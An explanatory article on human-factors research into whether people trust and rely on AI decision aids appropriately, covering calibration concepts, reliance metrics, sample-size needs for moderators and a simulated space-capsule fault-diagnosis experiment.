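# Experiments on whether people trust AI decision aids to the right degree

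## What it means to trust a decision aid to the right degree

An AI decision aid is a computer system that gives a person a prediction, recommendation or decision for a task the person is responsible for. Such aids help doctors read medical images, plant operators find the cause of an alarm and medics rank the wounded for treatment. All of them make mistakes, so their users can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. For several decades, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have run experiments to find out which of these errors people make and under what conditions. They typically give people an aid that is wrong some of the time and record what the people do with its output.

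### Trust and reliance

Suppose a dermatologist is examining a dark mole on a patient's back. An AI aid has analysed a photograph of the mole and classified it as benign. She is less sure, because the border looks ragged to her. She can send the patient home, or cut the mole out and have a laboratory examine it.

Her trust in the aid is her opinion of it, which is distinct from her reliance on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Both conditions hold in the clinic because she cannot see the cells under the skin, and if the mole is a melanoma, a delay may kill the patient. Reliance is behaviour, so she relies on the aid if she goes by its answer, whatever she would say about it on a questionnaire.

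Lee and See connect trust to behaviour using a chain from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour where circumstances permit. The dermatologist believes that the aid got most of last month's moles right, so she feels comfortable with it. She intends to follow it in doubtful cases, and she sends this patient home. But the last step can fail for reasons that have little to do with trust. If the software takes four minutes to load and the waiting room is full, she will not open it, even if she trusts it. A tired doctor may also accept "benign" from an aid she distrusts, because it ends the appointment. Lee and See name workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the machine among the factors that affect whether an attitude leads to action.

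The field's terminology makes it easy to confuse trust with reliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) use "behavioral trust" as another name for reliance, and they point out that other researchers broaden "reliance" to include trust in automated systems generally.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software that classifies skin lesions, treats trust as a psychological state of the user and trustworthiness as a set of properties of the system, such as competence and reliability. For trust between people, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had proposed ability, integrity and benevolence as the properties that count. Because a program cannot be benevolent, Lee and See recast the list as performance, process and purpose, as McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) recount in *Collaborative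 human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*. Performance is how reliable and accurate the aid is. Process is whether the way it works suits the task. An aid trained only on pale skin, for example, will suit some of the dermatologist's patients badly. Purpose is what the designers meant the aid for, which matters a lot if they built it to clear harmless moles out of a queue and the dermatologist is using it to rule out cancer.

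### Calibration and the ways to miss it

Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in an aid matches the aid's trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use "resolution" to mean how finely trust tracks capability. If an aid is right about 95% of ordinary moles but only 60% of moles under a fingernail, and a dermatologist feels almost equally confident about both, her trust has poor resolution, even if it is correct on average. They use "specificity" to mean whether trust attaches to a particular part of the system. The dermatologist might have good reason to trust the aid's measurement of a mole's width but doubt its diagnosis.

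Trust is an attitude. The corresponding standard for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. If the mole is a melanoma and the dermatologist sends the patient home because the aid labelled it "benign", she has overrelied. If the mole is harmless and she removes it despite that label, she has underrelied and left the patient with an unnecessary scar.

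Older papers use the terms misuse and disuse, from a 1997 article by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their potential benefits. Trust only partly explains such failures. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a review of research on self-driving cars, counts fourteen interrelated factors in Parasuraman and Riley's account, some drawn from data and some hypothetical.

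A person can have well-calibrated trust and still rely on an aid badly. Suppose a dermatologist knows that an aid is right about 80 of every 100 moles. If she follows every suggestion, she relies appropriately 80 times and overrelies 20 times. She does worse if she follows only 80% of the suggestions, to match the aid's accuracy, and picks her 20 rejections at random. On average, she will then reject 16 correct suggestions and 4 wrong ones, and still follow 16 wrong ones, so appropriate reliance drops to 68 cases. She gets above 80 only if more than half of the suggestions she rejects are wrong, which requires her to know something about moles that the aid's output does not already reflect.

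Spillner and colleagues call knowledge of this kind complementary. They also note that when the AI performs much better than most people, the obvious policy is to accept its suggestion every time. An experiment on such a task would reveal little about people's judgement.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Ventura and colleagues call the resulting mistakes commission errors and omission errors. The dermatologist makes a commission error if she sees the ragged border, knows what it can mean, and goes by "benign" anyway. She makes an omission error if the aid scans a photograph of the patient's whole back and marks nothing, so she never looks closely at the mole beside the shoulder blade. Because omission errors arise when the aid gives no warning, an experiment that displays an explicit suggestion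 on every case will tend to miss them, though it can catch commission errors.

A single wrong acceptance does not prove a bias. A doctor who has no evidence of her own does well to follow an aid that is right 80% of the time, even though she will make some mistakes by following it. Researchers count those mistakes as overreliance because they score the outcome. To show automation bias, they must also show that she discounted contrary evidence she had, or that she would have looked harder without the aid.

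### How much the machine does, and what it may do unasked

So far the aid has only offered an opinion about a photograph. Designers can also give it more of the work or let it act without the dermatologist's consent. These are separate choices, and experimenters vary both.

The degree of automation is the amount of work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A camera that finds and photographs every mole automates the first stage, and software that estimates the probability of melanoma from a photograph automates the second. Software that recommends removing the mole automates the third, and a program that books the operation automates the fourth. A designer can automate each stage to a different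 degree.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far to automate them. They argue that the choice matters because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A doctor whose aid recommends a course of action now checks conclusions she used to reach herself, and she may cope worse when the aid fails. That concern is behind the experiments on process control.

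Some specialists doubt that people's work divides so neatly into stages. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions then differ from what observers see in real life. The skin clinic example gives this view some support. The dermatologist looks, forms a suspicion, asks the patient whether the mole has grown, and looks again, so gathering information is hard to separate from analysing it. The four stages remain useful for describing what a machine does, which is mostly how experimenters use them.

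Autonomy is how far the AI may decide or act without a person's approval. (Psychologists also write of "perceived autonomy", by which they mean a person's own sense of control.) The usual labels refer to where the human stands:

- With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. The program prepares the booking and the dermatologist has to confirm it.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The program books the operation, and she can cancel.
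- With a human off the loop, the machine acts and nobody is in a position to intervene in time.

Moving the human from in the loop to on the loop also changes the skills she needs. Spillner and colleagues describe this as the difference between AI as advisor and human as supervisor. Someone who takes advice has to weigh it against her own reading of the case, and she risks trusting the aid so much that she disregards her own intuition. A supervisor has to spot the occasional anomaly in a stream of decisions that are mostly better than her own, and if she becomes too suspicious, she loses the benefit of the machine's accuracy.

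An aid can be high on one of these dimensions and low on the other. For example, a system might photograph the whole body, estimate the risk of every mole, choose which to remove and fill in the surgical booking, but send nothing until the dermatologist signs. It does nearly all of the work but has almost no autonomy. A small program that does very little can be fully autonomous within its small domain, for example if it reads the width of a mole from the dermatologist's notes and, when the width is over six millimetres, books another photograph in three months without anyone's approval.

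Many papers use "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably. The best-known scale in the field may contribute to the confusion. It has ten levels, and Parasuraman and colleagues adopted it from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At the lower levels, the computer offers a full set of options, then a narrowed set, then a single suggestion, so a higher number means the computer does more of the work. From the fifth level up, a higher number means the computer needs less permission. At the fifth level it acts if the human approves, at the sixth it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time, and at the tenth it acts and ignores the human. Because the scale combines work and permission in a single number, a paper that compares "high" with "low" automation may have changed either or both. It is safer to check what the aid did in each condition and whose approval it needed.

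### Differences between people

An average can hide that an aid helps some people and harms others, so many experimenters also look for moderators, which are characteristics of the person or situation that change the size or direction of an experimental effect. For example, if wrong advice lowers the accuracy of trainee dermatologists from 70% to 50%, and that of senior ones from 85% to 80%, the trainees lose 20 points and the seniors 5, so experience moderates the effect of wrong advice. If the seniors had dropped from 85% to 65%, both groups would have lost 20 points, and experience would not have moderated the effect. The seniors would still have been more accurate than the trainees, so a reader who saw only their higher scores might wrongly conclude that experience protects against bad advice.

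Researchers also cannot assign moderators of this kind, such as years of practice, at random, as they can with wrong advice. Senior doctors are older and may have more confidence in themselves, so experience, age or confidence could produce the difference between them and junior doctors.

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 studies and in 2015 published a model that helps sort such characteristics. It divides trust in automation into three layers. (*Trust in automated vehicles* traces these layers to earlier work by Marsh and Dibben.) One layer, dispositional trust, is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. McGrath and colleagues list age, gender, culture and personality among its sources in the model. Cognitive style, a person's habitual way of thinking and deciding, seems to fit here too.

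Situational trust depends on the difficulty and risk of the task, the workload, and the person's passing states, such as mood and attention. Hoff and Bashir also place self-confidence and domain expertise in this layer. Expertise lasts longer than a mood, but it fits here because it varies with the task. A dermatologist who is an expert on moles is close to a layperson when the aid shows her a knee scan.

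Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Part of it forms before the first use, and *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), a paper on AI assistants for programmers, lists its sources as experience with similar systems, brand reputation and insight into the technology. Knowledge of AI therefore falls under learned trust but domain expertise does not, although people with either are often called "experts". The rest develops during use, as people see the results and adjust how much they rely on the aid.

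That adjustment depends on good feedback. The dermatologist gets a laboratory report on every mole she removes, but she may hear nothing for years about the patients she sends home. She is therefore least likely to learn from the aid's most dangerous errors, in which it calls a malignant mole benign.

Two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier studies, differ on how much personal characteristics affect trust, as McGrath and colleagues report. Hancock and colleagues (2011) found that human characteristics had minimal influence on trust in robots, which depended mainly on the robot's own characteristics. Kaplan and colleagues (2021) found that human characteristics did predict trust in AI, with competence, expertise, culture and gender among the strongest predictors. The second result is a good reason to look for moderators in experiments with AI aids, but it concerns trust,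 and a doctor's expertise could change her opinion of an aid without changing what she does about a suspicious mole. *Trust in AI Revisited* adds that frameworks borrowed from research on automation remain largely theoretical and insufficiently validated when researchers apply them to AI. Hoff and Bashir's review ended with papers from 2013, and most of the systems in it were of an older kind than an aid that diagnoses from a photograph.

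## How the experiments measure trust, reliance and performance

### The standard trial

Most experiments on AI advice repeat one short procedure many times. A participant looks at a case, gives an answer, sees the aid's advice, and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, a name that Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley used in the 1990s for people taking advice from other people. Here the participant is the judge and the AI is the advisor.

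A dermatologist in one of these experiments would look at a photograph of a mole, choose "benign" or "malignant", see the aid's label, and choose again. The experimenters would use moles that a laboratory had already examined, so they could mark her first answer, the aid's label and her final answer right or wrong. Some experimenters write the aid's advice themselves, which lets them choose when it is wrong.

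A participant's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, shows what they would have done alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a doctor whose final answer is "benign" followed the aid or already thought so. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, and 20 of them collected this first answer.

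Four of the studies showed the advice from the start, some of them in addition to using another procedure. This is closer to a clinic where the aid's label is already on the image when the doctor opens it. But the experimenters then see only whether a participant's answer matches the aid's, and they have to measure unaided performance on a separate set of cases or with a separate group of people.

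Asking participants to answer before they see the advice has a drawback too, because it can change the behaviour being measured. Designers sometimes use the same step to reduce overreliance, and Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that it works. Experiments that include it may therefore underestimate how readily people follow advice they see before answering.

### Measures of reliance

When the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

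weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the dermatologist puts the chance of melanoma at 30%, the aid puts it at 70%, and she moves to 40%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the aid, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its number. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review has the fraction upside down.) If her first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight can't be calculated for that trial. In a group with a mean weight of 0.5, everyone might have moved halfway to the aid's estimate, or half might have copied it while the other half ignored it.

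For tasks with a fixed set of options, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the aid's. The switching rate, or switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the aid's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that does. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates their definitions case by case:

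- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person ended up with the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the dermatologist judges 100 moles. Both she and the aid are right in 56 cases, only the aid in 24, only she in 14, and neither in 6. She would score 70% alone, and the aid would score 80%. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree in exactly the 38 cases where one is right and the other is wrong. She switches to the aid's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where only the aid is right, and keeps her own answer in 7 of the 14 where only she is right.

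| Her first answer | Aid's advice | Her final answer | Cases | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Left out |

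The table assumes that she never abandons an answer the aid has just confirmed. This is realistic, since at most six of the 75 people in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) ever abandoned a confirmed answer, though each did 40 two-option trials.

Her relative AI reliance is 18/24, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 7/14, or 50%. Her final accuracy is 56 + 18 + 7, or 81%, one point better than the aid alone, because she rejects 7 of its wrong suggestions and only 6 of its right ones. With perfect reliance, she would switch in all 24 cases and keep her own answer in all 14, reaching 94%.

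If she had switched just as often, in 25 of the 38 disagreements, but at random, she would on average have corrected about 16 of her 24 mistakes and kept about 5 of her 14 right answers, for a final accuracy of about 77%. Her switching rate would still have been 66% and her agreement fraction 87%. Her sense of when to switch therefore raised her accuracy by about four percentage points, a gain that neither measure reflects.

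The two relative rates do capture it when read together. Someone who switches blindly in a proportion *p* of disagreements will have, on average, a relative AI reliance of *p* and a relative self-reliance of 1 − *p*, which add up to 100% whatever *p* is. The dermatologist's add up to 125%. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tests people who take advice from a language model, instead divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. This appropriate reliance ratio is 75/50, or 1.5, for the dermatologist and 1 for anyone who switches blindly.

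An experimental treatment that raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance may simply have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a pattern like this for explanations that show people similar examples. Relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with these explanations than with ones that listed the features the AI had used. Relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. The intervals are wide and the comparison groups differ, but people seem to have followed the aid more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

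An overall score for appropriate decisions can rise even if people have become no better at spotting an aid's mistakes. If the aid is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

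Papers also calculate overreliance differently. In her 100 decisions, the dermatologist gave up a right answer for a wrong one 7 times. One formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides this by all initial disagreements, which gives 7/38, or 18%. Dividing by the cases where she was right and the aid was wrong gives 7/14, or 50%. An older method counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, including the 6 cases where she had already made the same mistake, which gives 13/20, or 65%. Ten of the 22 studies in the review used the older method and ten used Schemmer's, so comparing overreliance rates across papers requires checking each paper's formula.

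### How well anyone could have done

Perfect reliance is a harsh standard, since nobody knows at the time which of the 38 disagreements the aid got right. Guo, Wu and colleagues argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that scoring people by hindsight also leads to contradictions. If a person working with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, that suggests people rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they count as relying on the AI too much.

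Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker. She sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and must choose either the person's answer or the AI's. She knows how often each is right in cases that look like this one, but not which is right this time.

Suppose that 25 of the dermatologist's 38 disagreements with the aid concern ordinary moles, and that the aid is right in 21 of them. The other 13 concern moles under a fingernail, where the aid is right in 3 and she is right in 10. The rational decision-maker follows the aid on every ordinary mole and the dermatologist on every mole under a fingernail, and so gets 56 + 21 + 10, or 87, cases right. This is the rational benchmark, *R*. It is below 94 because a visible fingernail is only a rough guide to who is right.

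The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always following whichever partner is better overall, here the aid, which scores 80. The difference between *R* and *R*₀, 7 cases, is the most that combining the two could add. The dermatologist's actual score, *B*, is 81, one case above the baseline, so she achieved one seventh of the possible gain.

The framework then divides the rest of the gap into two parts. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two answers differ. They ask what the rational decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did, but could choose the best cases in which to do it. Call this score *R*ₘ. Then:

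reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

The dermatologist followed the aid in 25 of 38 disagreements, which is the rational rate, so *R*ₘ is 87, her reliance loss is zero, and her discrimination loss is 6/7. By the usual definition, she overrelied 7 times and underrelied 6 times. By Guo and colleagues' definition, she did neither, because she followed the aid the right number of times, though not always on the right moles. She needs to learn about fingernails, and telling her to trust the aid more or less would not help.

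Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three published experiments:

- Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even a perfectly rational person could have added almost nothing to it, so the task was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.
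- Gagan Bansal and colleagues had used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The participants working with it beat both the AI alone and people alone. They followed it more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected overreliance as the reason that explanations brought no improvement. In the reanalysis the reliance loss was very small, and nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.
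- Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, with some participants seeing the AI's prediction from the start and others answering first. They had found no clear differences in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Committing to an answer seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely.

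These results depend on estimating what a rational person could have known, which is hard when every case is different. If an experiment uses each hotel review only once, its data don't show how often the AI is right about reviews just like it. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the observed data as the full truth, which in effect gives the rational decision-maker the answer to every unique case. In the mole example, that would raise the benchmark back to 94 and double the dermatologist's apparent loss from following the aid on the wrong moles, from 6 cases to 12. They call this an upper bound and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together. The method also covers only choices between two answers, so it does not suit a doctor who settles on an estimate midway between 30% and 70%.

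*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, examined whether people working with an AI outperform the better of the two alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An aid therefore usually improves a person's performance, but the two together often do worse than the aid would alone.

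The average combines gains and losses. Combining people with the AI tended to help when the people were better to begin with and to hurt when the AI was better. This makes sense in terms of the 38 disagreements, because the better the AI is, the fewer of them the person can be right about, and the more each blind override lowers the expected score. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in decision tasks and more favourable results in tasks that involved creating something, though far fewer of their experiments were of that kind. They measured performance, not reliance, so their result does not show whether the pairs lost points by following the AI at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases.

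### Asking people what they think

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. Yang and colleagues used several common instruments in one experiment. Their participants memorised pictures and then tried to pick out the ones they had seen, with advice from an image recognition aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Before starting, they answered six questions about how readily they trust machines in general. After every trial they moved a slider between "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely". At the end they filled in two questionnaires. One, by Jian and colleagues, has twelve items such as "I am wary of the automated decision aid" and "The automated decision aid is dependable". The other, by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, asks people how predictable the aid is and how far they can count on it.

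Slider ratings of trust differed more between the two groups than questionnaire scores did. On scales running to 100, the average slider rating at the last trial was 57 in the group whose aid was 70% reliable and 74 in the group whose aid was 80% reliable. The corresponding scores were 51 and 54 on Jian's questionnaire, and 53 and 56 on Muir and Moray's. An experimenter who had used only a questionnaire might have concluded that a ten-point difference in reliability hardly affected trust. The reason may be that people used the slider straight after feedback on the last answer, while a question about whether the aid is "deceptive" concerns something other than its error rate.

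Newer scales break trust into parts. Ventura and colleagues used the Trust in AI Scale, whose dimensions include ability, integrity and transparency. They also describe the Trust of Automated Systems Test, which separates how well people feel they understand a system from how well they think it performs. Questions about transparency or understanding measure perceived transparency, which can differ between two people looking at the same screen. If a trust score includes perceived transparency, the two will correlate partly because the same answers count toward both.

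Questions about perceived alignment also need precise wording, because a person could agree with only one of the statements "The AI decides as I would" and "The AI cares about the same things as I do." *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the two by letting people choose among AI advisors that match them in the decision they recommend, the values behind it, or both. The difference matters most for moral and personal advice, where there may be no correct answer to check. Experimenters can also compute an alignment score from the decisions themselves, as in research on battlefield triage, but that score does not measure whether people notice the match.

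*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Many people could therefore say they rely on an aid when they don't, or the reverse. Participants who used the underlying evidence more in their decisions reported relying on the AI less.

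The gap has several causes besides the workload and self-confidence that Lee and See name. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, and that people can trust an aid highly merely because it agrees with them. Trust questionnaires also measure how people feel about the aid in general, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely on it. The dermatologist could feel the same about the aid all morning and still follow it on one mole and overrule it on the next, because she has a clear view of the second.

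Experiments can measure behaviour in more than one way, and those that record only agreement with the AI can miss other effects. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people hard medical questions and a language model's answers, with or without the model's uncertainty marked. They recorded how often people agreed with the model, how confident people were in their own answers, and whether they checked the answer on the internet. Marking uncertain words raised agreement. Marking uncertain steps in the reasoning left agreement unchanged, but people checked less and were less confident in their own answers.

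### Are calibration and reliance separate measurements?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way. A typical experiment makes the aid more or less trustworthy and counts how often people follow it. Some papers call this count a measure of calibrated trust, while others call it appropriate reliance. If Benk and Sokol are right, a finding that "calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance" may only relate the same behavior to itself.

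The objection is strong against studies that infer trust from agreement, but experimenters could instead ask the dermatologist how many of the 100 moles she expects the aid to get right and compare her answer with the true figure. If she correctly says 80, her estimate is perfectly calibrated, even though she handled 13 of the 38 disagreements badly. Measuring calibration and reliance separately lets experimenters find out how often people show good calibration without good reliance, or the reverse.

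Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK 15 skin lesions each, with an AI's assessment of every one. They scored calibration as the gap between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance, rather than inferring trust from whether people followed advice. They asked participants separately how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy they found it and how accurate they thought it was, but participants could hardly distinguish between the three. Estimates of accuracy are easier to score than ratings of trust. An estimate of 70% can be compared with the aid's actual accuracy, but it is not obvious how often an aid should be right to deserve a trust rating of 70 out of 100. However, accuracy estimates leave out whatever trust involves beyond expected accuracy.

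Benk and Sokol object more broadly that both measures presuppose a correct answer. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI for the shorter of two paths, gets the right answer, follows it, and is injured in a storm because that path has no shelter. Her reliance was appropriate by any formula above, but the advice did not serve her well. They make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues, whose rational decision-maker needs to know in advance what counts as a good outcome. This limits where the formulas apply, because all these measures require known correct answers. Researchers in a laboratory can establish whether a mole was malignant, but for many decisions outside a laboratory nobody can supply such an answer.

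### How trust changes between trials

A questionnaire at the end of an experiment measures trust only once, although trust changes throughout. Yang and colleagues asked for a trust rating after each of the 40 trials, so they could see what changed it. Right advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on what else happened in the trial, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points, so it took roughly three right answers to make up for one wrong one.

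Trust also depended on the outcome for the participant. After wrong advice, it fell by 5.0 points on average if the participant had given up a right answer to follow the advice, and by 3.7 if the participant had resisted. The aid had made the same kind of mistake both times. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out. Right advice raised trust more when it corrected a participant's mistake (1.9 points) than when it confirmed what the participant already thought (1.2 points). This difference is also a little odd because the aid was equally correct in both cases, though a correct answer is certainly more useful to someone who didn't already have it.

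The participants learned after every trial whether their final answer was right. Ventura and colleagues gave people no feedback on the 15 skin lesions they judged, and calibration did not improve from the first case to the last. The lack of feedback may be the reason, or 15 cases may be too few. Either way, an experiment with instant feedback is a poor guide to what happens in a skin clinic, where feedback is slow and patchy. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies still measure reliance as a set of separate decisions and do not track how it changes over time.

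### How many people a moderator requires

Testing whether an aid affects junior and senior doctors differently requires many more participants than testing whether it has an effect at all. The simplest design has two factors with two levels each. Half the participants see an explanation with the advice and half do not, and each half has as many juniors as seniors. The main effect is the average difference that the explanation makes. The interaction is the difference between its effects on juniors and seniors, and shows whether experience is a moderator.

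By convention, researchers plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size at the 5% significance level. The effect then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical amount by which an estimate misses through chance. With *N* people and one score per person, the standard error of the main effect is 2/√*N* standard deviations. The standard error of the interaction is twice as large, 4/√*N*, because each of the two effects being compared comes from only half the people, and the errors in both add to the error in the difference. Doubling the standard error means that the study needs four times as many people:

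| Effect to detect | Example: effect of the explanation on juniors and on seniors | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 0.4 standard deviations | 0.4 and 0.4 | (2.8 × 2 / 0.4)² = 196 |
| Interaction of 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.2 | (2.8 × 4 / 0.4)² = 784 |
| Interaction of 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.3 | (2.8 × 4 / 0.2)² = 3,136 |

The interaction in the last row, in which an explanation helps everyone but helps juniors somewhat more, is probably the most realistic. Few experiments have close to the 3,136 participants needed to detect it. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants. In a balanced design, that is enough to detect an interaction of about 0.64 standard deviations, which means the explanation would have to help one group far more than the other.

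Recruiting enough participants is harder when a study needs experts, because experts are scarce. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used novices. If only one participant in five is a senior doctor, the required sample rises from the 784 people in the table to 1,225, because the small senior group gives a less precise estimate. Having each doctor judge more moles makes that doctor's score more precise, but comparing kinds of doctor still requires enough doctors of each kind. Experimenters can recruit fewer people by showing everyone both versions of the aid, so that each participant serves as their own comparison. How many fewer depends on how consistent people are between versions.

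Small studies can miss real effects and overestimate the ones they find. Yang and colleagues tested whether people's general propensity to trust machines changed how their trust shifted after right and wrong advice, and found no significant effect. They had chosen their sample size of 75 people to detect a large effect, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. When a small study does find a significant interaction, the estimate is likely to be too big, because a modest interaction reaches significance in a small sample only when chance exaggerates it.

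## Process control: giving the machine more of the work

Operators in power stations and chemical plants spend most of a shift watching while automatic controllers keep pressures and temperatures within limits. When something breaks, the operator has to find the cause and hold the process steady until the repair is done. Designers can hand any part of that work to a machine. It might only name the fault, name it and recommend a response, or also carry out the response. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compares these three kinds of aid to see what people gain and lose as the machine does more.

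### A space capsule with hidden readings

The plant was a computer simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule, which controls oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine faults, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, could occur in the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems. When one did, an alarm came on, and the operator had to identify the fault and send the matching repair order. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the operator controlled the affected subsystem by hand. A wrong order left the alarm on. Meanwhile, operators had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

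The three aids shared this work with the operator differently:

- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left the rest to the operator.
- The recommendation aid also listed the actions to take.
- The execution aid also carried out those actions, once the operator had confirmed them.

The three aids covered successively more of the four stages of automation. The first stopped at analysing information, the second also selected a decision, and the third also carried it out. All three gave the same diagnoses. The experiment varied the degree of automation but not autonomy, because even the third aid waited for human approval before acting.

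Operators had to click on a tank level, valve flow or history graph to see it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds. Manzey and colleagues could therefore see from the log which evidence each person had opened before accepting a diagnosis. Checking a diagnosis took two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for harder ones. For the hardest, the operator had to open two readings and make two adjustments to the system to see how it responded.

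The participants were 56 engineering students. After a long training session and a test on the faults, they were randomly assigned to four groups of 14. Three groups each had one of the aids, and the fourth had none. The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six matched faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The three groups with aids had them for the next three blocks, then worked by hand again in the fifth.

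The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 matched faults in the aided blocks, but the fourth block ended with a seventh fault, which the aid misdiagnosed. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and had warned them to check every diagnosis before sending a repair order.

### What the students gained and lost

| | Diagnosis aid | Recommendation aid | Execution aid |
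|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time with oxygen out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

While the aids worked, students with any of the three diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% in the group without an aid. The execution aid helped most. Its advantage in stabilising the oxygen is unsurprising because it did this by itself, though its lead over the recommendation aid fell just short of significance. Workload ratings also fell furthest in the group using it, and that group's carbon dioxide records improved at once, while those of the other aided groups improved more slowly.

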